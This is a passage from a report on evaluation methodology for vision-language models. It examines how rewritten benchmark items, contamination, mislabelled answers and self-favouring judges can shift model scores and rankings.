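The smallest model's score on the same benchmark, HallusionBench, instead rose from 32.8 to 91.8 per cent in one round. This gain accounts for more than half of the rise in the simple mean of its seven scores. However, HallusionBench uses yes-or-no questions, and 32.8 per cent is well below what guessing should achieve. Some of the improvement probably came from the model giving answers in a form that the scoring could recognise.

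Answer format matters in *MM-DataLoop* as well. Its highest-scoring version averaged 5.32 points more than the base model, and about 70 per cent of that gain came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMBench. When Peng, Ju and colleagues broke down version 29's results by answer type, its scores were an average of 3.68 points higher than the base model's across groups of questions with options, and 2.14 points lower across groups that required a number or free text. None of the five benchmarks was designed to test false premises, so this breakdown does not show whether the model became better or worse at noticing when a question asks about something missing from the image.

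## What does drift do to benchmark scores?

Drift can raise or lower a benchmark score. A model loses marks if it correctly objects to a false premise that the stored answer ignores, and gains them if it accepts the premise. Two models can therefore swap ranks although neither has got better or worse. The available studies do not isolate this effect in a rewritten benchmark, but they show how rewriting changes scores, how wrong stored answers go undetected, and how models score higher on tests they wrote themselves.

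### Why developers rewrite test questions

One reason is that models may have seen the test during training. In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared three popular benchmarks with three large training collections. They used an automatic similarity score to find test images with a near-identical training image and counted these as contaminated. They then had GPT-4 decide whether the training image's caption gave away the answer. Up to 84 per cent of a benchmark's images were contaminated, and up to 33 per cent were contaminated together with their answers. *MMBench-Live* (2026) responds to the same worry with a benchmark that keeps changing.

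Developers also rewrite questions because old tests become too easy. Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2025), in *KBE-DME*, argue that high scores on established datasets no longer separate the best models and that building new datasets by hand takes too long.

A third reason is format. *DatBench* removed the answer options from AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and the average score of its 27 models fell from 77.6 to 40.5 per cent. Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If every question had four options, and models guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, a score of 77.6 per cent would mean that they knew about 70 per cent of the answers. Guessing would then account for about 7 points of the drop, and the other 30 would need another cause. The options may have helped models work out the answer, or the questions may have had several good answers without them.

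### Editing the picture and the question

Yang and colleagues' method, Vision-Language Bootstrapping (VLB), changes an existing test item but always keeps its answer. It has three ways to edit the image:

- GPT-4V suggests objects that would not affect the answer, with coordinates, and an image editor paints one in.
- GPT-4V picks an irrelevant object from a numbered outline of the scene, and the editor removes it.
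- The editor extends the background to 1.5 times the original size.

It also has four ways to edit the question. A model can replace words with synonyms, rephrase the sentence as a different kind of person might, add a relevant description of the image, or add a paragraph unrelated to the question.

A judge model, InternVL-2, then checks whether the new item is consistent with the original. If the item fails this check, VLB tries again, and after five failures it uses the original item.

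The table shows the effect on MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. The averages cover nine models, one of which was InternVL-2.

| Change | Average change in score (points) | Change for InternVL-2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Add an object | −5.8 | −8.3 |
| Extend the background | −2.3 | −5.6 |
| Remove an object | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Replace words | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| Rephrase the sentence | −1.1 | −1.1 |
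| Add a relevant description | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| Add an irrelevant paragraph | −3.2 | −3.1 |

Combining an added object with an irrelevant paragraph had a larger effect. On the full MMBench, GPT-4o fell from 85.3 to 79.6 per cent and InternVL-2 from 86.8 to 78.0, so they swapped first and second place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 82.4 to 69.0, and from fourth place to last among eight models.

Yang and colleagues had people check 2,100 items that the judge had passed, 100 for each kind of edit on each of three benchmarks. Twenty people reviewed the items for each kind of edit, and an item counted as consistent only if more than half of its reviewers approved it. On average, 96 per cent of the edited images and 97 per cent of the edited questions passed. Without the judge, people had approved only 81 to 84 per cent of the images with an added object. In one failure, an added laptop hid most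 of a cat, and the question was about the cat's size.

This is a good result for an automatic filter, but the remaining errors are large compared with some of the score changes. If 3 per cent of the edited questions no longer fitted their answers, a model that had answered all of those correctly before the edit could lose 3 points. The average loss from new wording was 1.1 to 1.6 points, so broken questions could account for all of it. They are less likely to explain all of the 5.8-point loss from added objects. However, the 96 per cent is an average over three kinds of image edit, and adding an object was the riskiest.

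Neither the judge nor the human reviewers had to decide whether added text was true of the image, which is what matters most here. For the two edits that add text, the judge had to decide whether the question was the same in the old and new versions, and the reviewers likewise judged whether the two were equivalent. The prompt GPT-4V received for irrelevant paragraphs includes the phrase "let your imagination run wild". One result begins with a cookbook on a kitchen cupboard that invites people to a baking challenge, but the question that follows is about the floor. If the picture contained no cookbook, the item could still pass both checks, much as the question about the kettle beside the mug would.

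Some of the printed examples have other faults. The paper's example of rephrasing turns "How does photosynthesis work?" into a question about how the light-dependent and light-independent reactions differ, which needs a different answer. A "relevant description" for the question "Is there a baseball bat in this image?" leaks the answer by mentioning a batter "poised to swing". Such leakage may explain part of the 2.9-point gain.

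The evidence that VLB reduces contamination is also odd. Among SEEDBench questions whose images had a close match in COCO, GPT-4 judged that the caption gave away the answer to 95 per cent before rephrasing and 64 per cent afterwards. A caption that answers a question should also answer a faithful paraphrase of it, so either GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on wording or some paraphrases had changed the question.

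### What a lower score can mean

A model may do worse on a rewritten test because it had memorised the old one, because the new questions are harder, or because they are broken. These causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Model that never saw the test | Model that memorised the test | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
| Harder questions | Score falls | Score falls | More mistakes, but they accept the stored answers when shown them |
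| Broken questions | Score falls | Score falls | They dispute the stored answers or say the image gives none |

Yang and colleagues compared models whose exposure to the test was unknown, so their results cannot separate the causes. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* by training some copies of a model on the test itself. They then altered each image so that a different option became correct, for example by changing the limit on a road sign from 35 to 45. A model that has memorised the old answer should now get the question wrong.

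On MMStar, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 37.8 to 69.3 per cent on the altered items, while a copy trained on the test three times fell from 54.3 to 38.2. The original Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 62.0 to 78.2, while its most heavily trained copy fell from 99.0 to 56.0. Because the original models improved, neither greater difficulty nor broken items can explain why the trained copies got worse.

That conclusion depends on careful filtering. The researchers kept only items that a person could answer without ambiguity, which left 440 of 765 altered items from one benchmark and 495 of 1,500 from the other. (The paper also gives the second figure as 478.) An earlier prompt produced more invalid images, and with those images the untrained models scored much lower than on the original test. Without the human check, that drop could have been mistaken for a sign of memorisation.

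An automatic filter was a rougher substitute for human review. OpenAI's o3 kept 294 of the 765 items, including 41 that people had rejected, and discarded 187 of the 440 that people had approved. The contrast between trained and untrained models remained, so a filter that discards many good items can still be useful for this comparison.

The method may miss slight contamination. The altered images were often clearer than the originals, so a slightly contaminated model might improve on them too. When the researchers mixed one benchmark into a much larger training set and trained a model on it once, the model scored only 1.8 points lower on the altered items than on the originals, a difference of eight items.

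Rewording alone is a weak defence against memorisation. Park, Cai and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on paraphrases of the MMStar questions, and its score on the original wording rose from 37.8 to as much as 62.4 per cent. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) says that a model may recognise a question after a small change, but that a large change may make the question ambiguous. The paper proposes changing the task instead, for example by having the model describe the image or write a question about it.

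*KBE-DME* makes larger changes, replacing the answers as well as the questions. GPT-4o breaks each item into facts of the form (subject, relation, object), then adds a fact about the old answer and uses that fact's object as the new answer. In an invented example, "What stands to the left of the kettle?" has the answer "A toaster". Adding the fact (toaster, browns, bread) gives "What food does the appliance to the left of the kettle brown?", with the answer "Bread". The method can add up to three facts.

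Adding one fact changed the ranking of the five tested models. On the original OK-VQA questions, LLaVA-OV came first with 53.5 per cent and GPT-4o third with 50.3. After the addition, GPT-4o came first with 47.6 and LLaVA-OV last with 36.5. The scores alone don't show why the ranking changed. LLaVA-OV may have memorised the old test, or it may know less about the world. GPT-4o's rise in rank could partly reflect an advantage on its own test, because it also extracted the facts, wrote the questions and marked the answers.

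### How many bad items a screen finds

The table shows what *DatBench* removed from six existing datasets using the screen described earlier, in which GPT-5.2 reviews the questions that every model gets wrong.

| Dataset | Items | Failed by every model | Removed | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (documents) | 5,349 | 6 | 2 | 0.04 |
| VQA v2 (photographs) | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7 |
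| AI2D (science diagrams) | 3,088 | 342 | 131 | 4.2 |
| ChartQAPro (difficult charts) | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2 |
| MMMU-Pro (exam questions) | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3 |
| MME-RealWorld (video monitoring) | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8 |

These shares do not measure drift. Experts wrote the ChartQAPro questions, and many of the faults in MME-RealWorld come from blurred images. *DatBench* may have introduced some of the ambiguity in AI2D, because it removes the answer options before it looks for bad items. The researchers also chose to discard too much rather than too little, and accept that GPT-5.2 may sometimes mistake valid specialist reasoning for an error.

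The opposite mistake is harder to see. If even one model matches a wrong stored answer, the item never reaches GPT-5.2. Haolin Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much such a screen misses, using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that people have since labelled again. All 66 image classifiers in the main experiment got the same 1,892 of 50,000 images wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole collection. The share of all wrong labels that the screen catches is therefore about

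0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 = 0.21

Most of the labels the screen flags are bad, but it misses nearly four fifths of the bad labels because at least one classifier predicts each of them. These figures come from image classification and may differ for questions. Still, a low removal rate, such as the 0.7 per cent for VQA v2, is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Haolin Guo found that in 19 per cent of a sample of 50,000 VQA v2 questions, fewer than half of the ten annotators had given the official answer. Such disagreement doesn't prove the answers wrong, but it shows how much doubt can remain about items that some model answers "correctly".

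### When the worse model wins

An invented example shows why the missed items matter. Model A answers 80 per cent of valid questions correctly and rejects every false premise. Model B answers 76 per cent of valid questions correctly but goes along with false premises, and matches the stored answer on 90 per cent of unsupported items. If a share *u* of the benchmark is unsupported, their scores are:

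A = 80(1 − *u*)

B = 76(1 − *u*) + 90*u*

| Unsupported items (%) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| 4.3 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 77.4 |

The scores are equal when 4(1 − *u*) = 90*u*, so *u* = 4/94, or about 4.3 per cent. Above that, the benchmark ranks the worse model first. If B scored 79 per cent on valid questions instead of 76, the order would reverse above 1.1 per cent. When models have close scores, a small share of unsupported questions can therefore reverse their ranking.

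Not every unsupported item favours B. If the stored answer for the colour of the kettle's black lid is "Red", both models should answer "Black" and lose the mark. Suppose the unsupported 10 per cent of the benchmark is made up of 4 percentage points of items like the mug question and 6 of items like the lid question. B then gets 68.4 points from valid items and 3.6 from the mug items, for a total of 72.0, the same as A. The ranking therefore depends on how many false premises models can gain marks by accepting, which most audits do not report.

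A screen for items that every model fails could flag at most 10 in 100 questions like the one about the mug. Once someone has found the faulty items, though, dropping them is enough to restore the scores of 80 and 76. Replacing their stored answers with objections would instead reward A, as benchmarks with deliberate false premises do.

*DatBench* also calculates the correlation between getting each question right and doing well overall, which might catch some of these items. A negative correlation means that weaker models tend to do better on the question than stronger ones, and *DatBench* leaves such items until last when it selects a smaller test set. With 2 per cent of items unsupported, the mug question would look suspicious, because B gets it right but A has the higher total. At 10 per cent, B has the higher total, so the question would look like a good test of ability. The method therefore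 works only if the unsupported items have not already changed the ranking and if stronger models object more often, which was not true of GPT-5 in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

Errors change rankings more often in some benchmarks than in others. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that an earlier model had failed to classify, and Haolin Guo found that 32 per cent of its images from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo accepted only labels that people had confirmed, the best model's score rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, because two larger corrections mostly offset each other. About 26 per cent of the answers originally counted as errors were correct, and 13 per cent of those counted as successes were wrong. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

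*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) found a similar pattern when a judge model reconsidered answers that automatic marking had rejected. On the ST-VQA dataset, this raised scores by an average of 9.2 points. The smallest gap between neighbouring models was 1.4 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. On two other datasets, only one neighbouring pair swapped places. Corrections that raise every model's score by a similar amount do not change their order. In the invented example, the models gain unequally because only one of them objects.

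Rankings can be much less stable on other benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a test in which models turn questions into database queries, and found only a weak correlation between the models' rankings before and after the corrections. Building one test from another can also concentrate errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times its error rate. Neither study concerns rewritten visual questions.

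### When related models write, answer and mark the test

Drift can favour models that make the same mistakes as the rewriter. Suppose a rewriter mistakes a shadow on the worktop for a mug, asks what stands beside the kettle and stores "A mug" as the answer. A model from the same family may make the same mistake and be marked correct, while an unrelated model that says there is only a shadow is marked wrong. If the judge also comes from that family, it may confirm the stored answer and reject the unrelated model's objection.

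Even a small advantage can matter. In an invented example, 5 per cent of stored answers contain such misreadings, and a related model repeats 60 per cent of them while an unrelated one repeats 10 per cent. The related model would gain 0.05 × (60 − 10) = 2.5 points over the unrelated one, which is more than many gaps on a leaderboard.

The best evidence of such favouritism comes from text-only tasks. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in four less widely used languages, and all three translated them into English. When a model scored translations of its own texts, it ranked itself first on average.

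Xu and colleagues measured the bias as the difference between the average rank a model gave itself and the average rank the other two gave it. When each model wrote the texts but an independent program scored the translations, the bias was 0.09 to 0.24 places in the model's own favour. When the model also scored the translations, it was 0.26 to 0.55 places. The bias arises partly because a model's own texts are similar to one another and suit its habits, so it translates them better than the other models do. More varied texts reduced the bias, though not equally for all three models.

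Other studies find the same tendency in test writing and in judging. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models tend to write mathematics and language tests that favour themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is biased or that it is neutral.

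There is less evidence from visual questions, and it is mixed. GPT-4o's score rose on *KBE-DME*, which would be consistent with a bias towards its own questions. In VLB, however, InternVL-2 judged the edited items, and its MMBench score still fell more than any other model's when an object was added. InternVL-2 had a narrower role, since it checked changes to existing items and did not write the answers.

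Testing for shared errors would require having several models each rewrite the same benchmark, then having the same set of models answer every version. If a model scores higher on the version it rewrote than on the others, people can inspect the items responsible and check whether each is a good question that suits the model's style or a mistake in the benchmark that the model shares. Using unrelated models to write and judge would reduce the risk of shared errors but not remove it. Human review, like that used for the multi-view benchmark, would be more independent.
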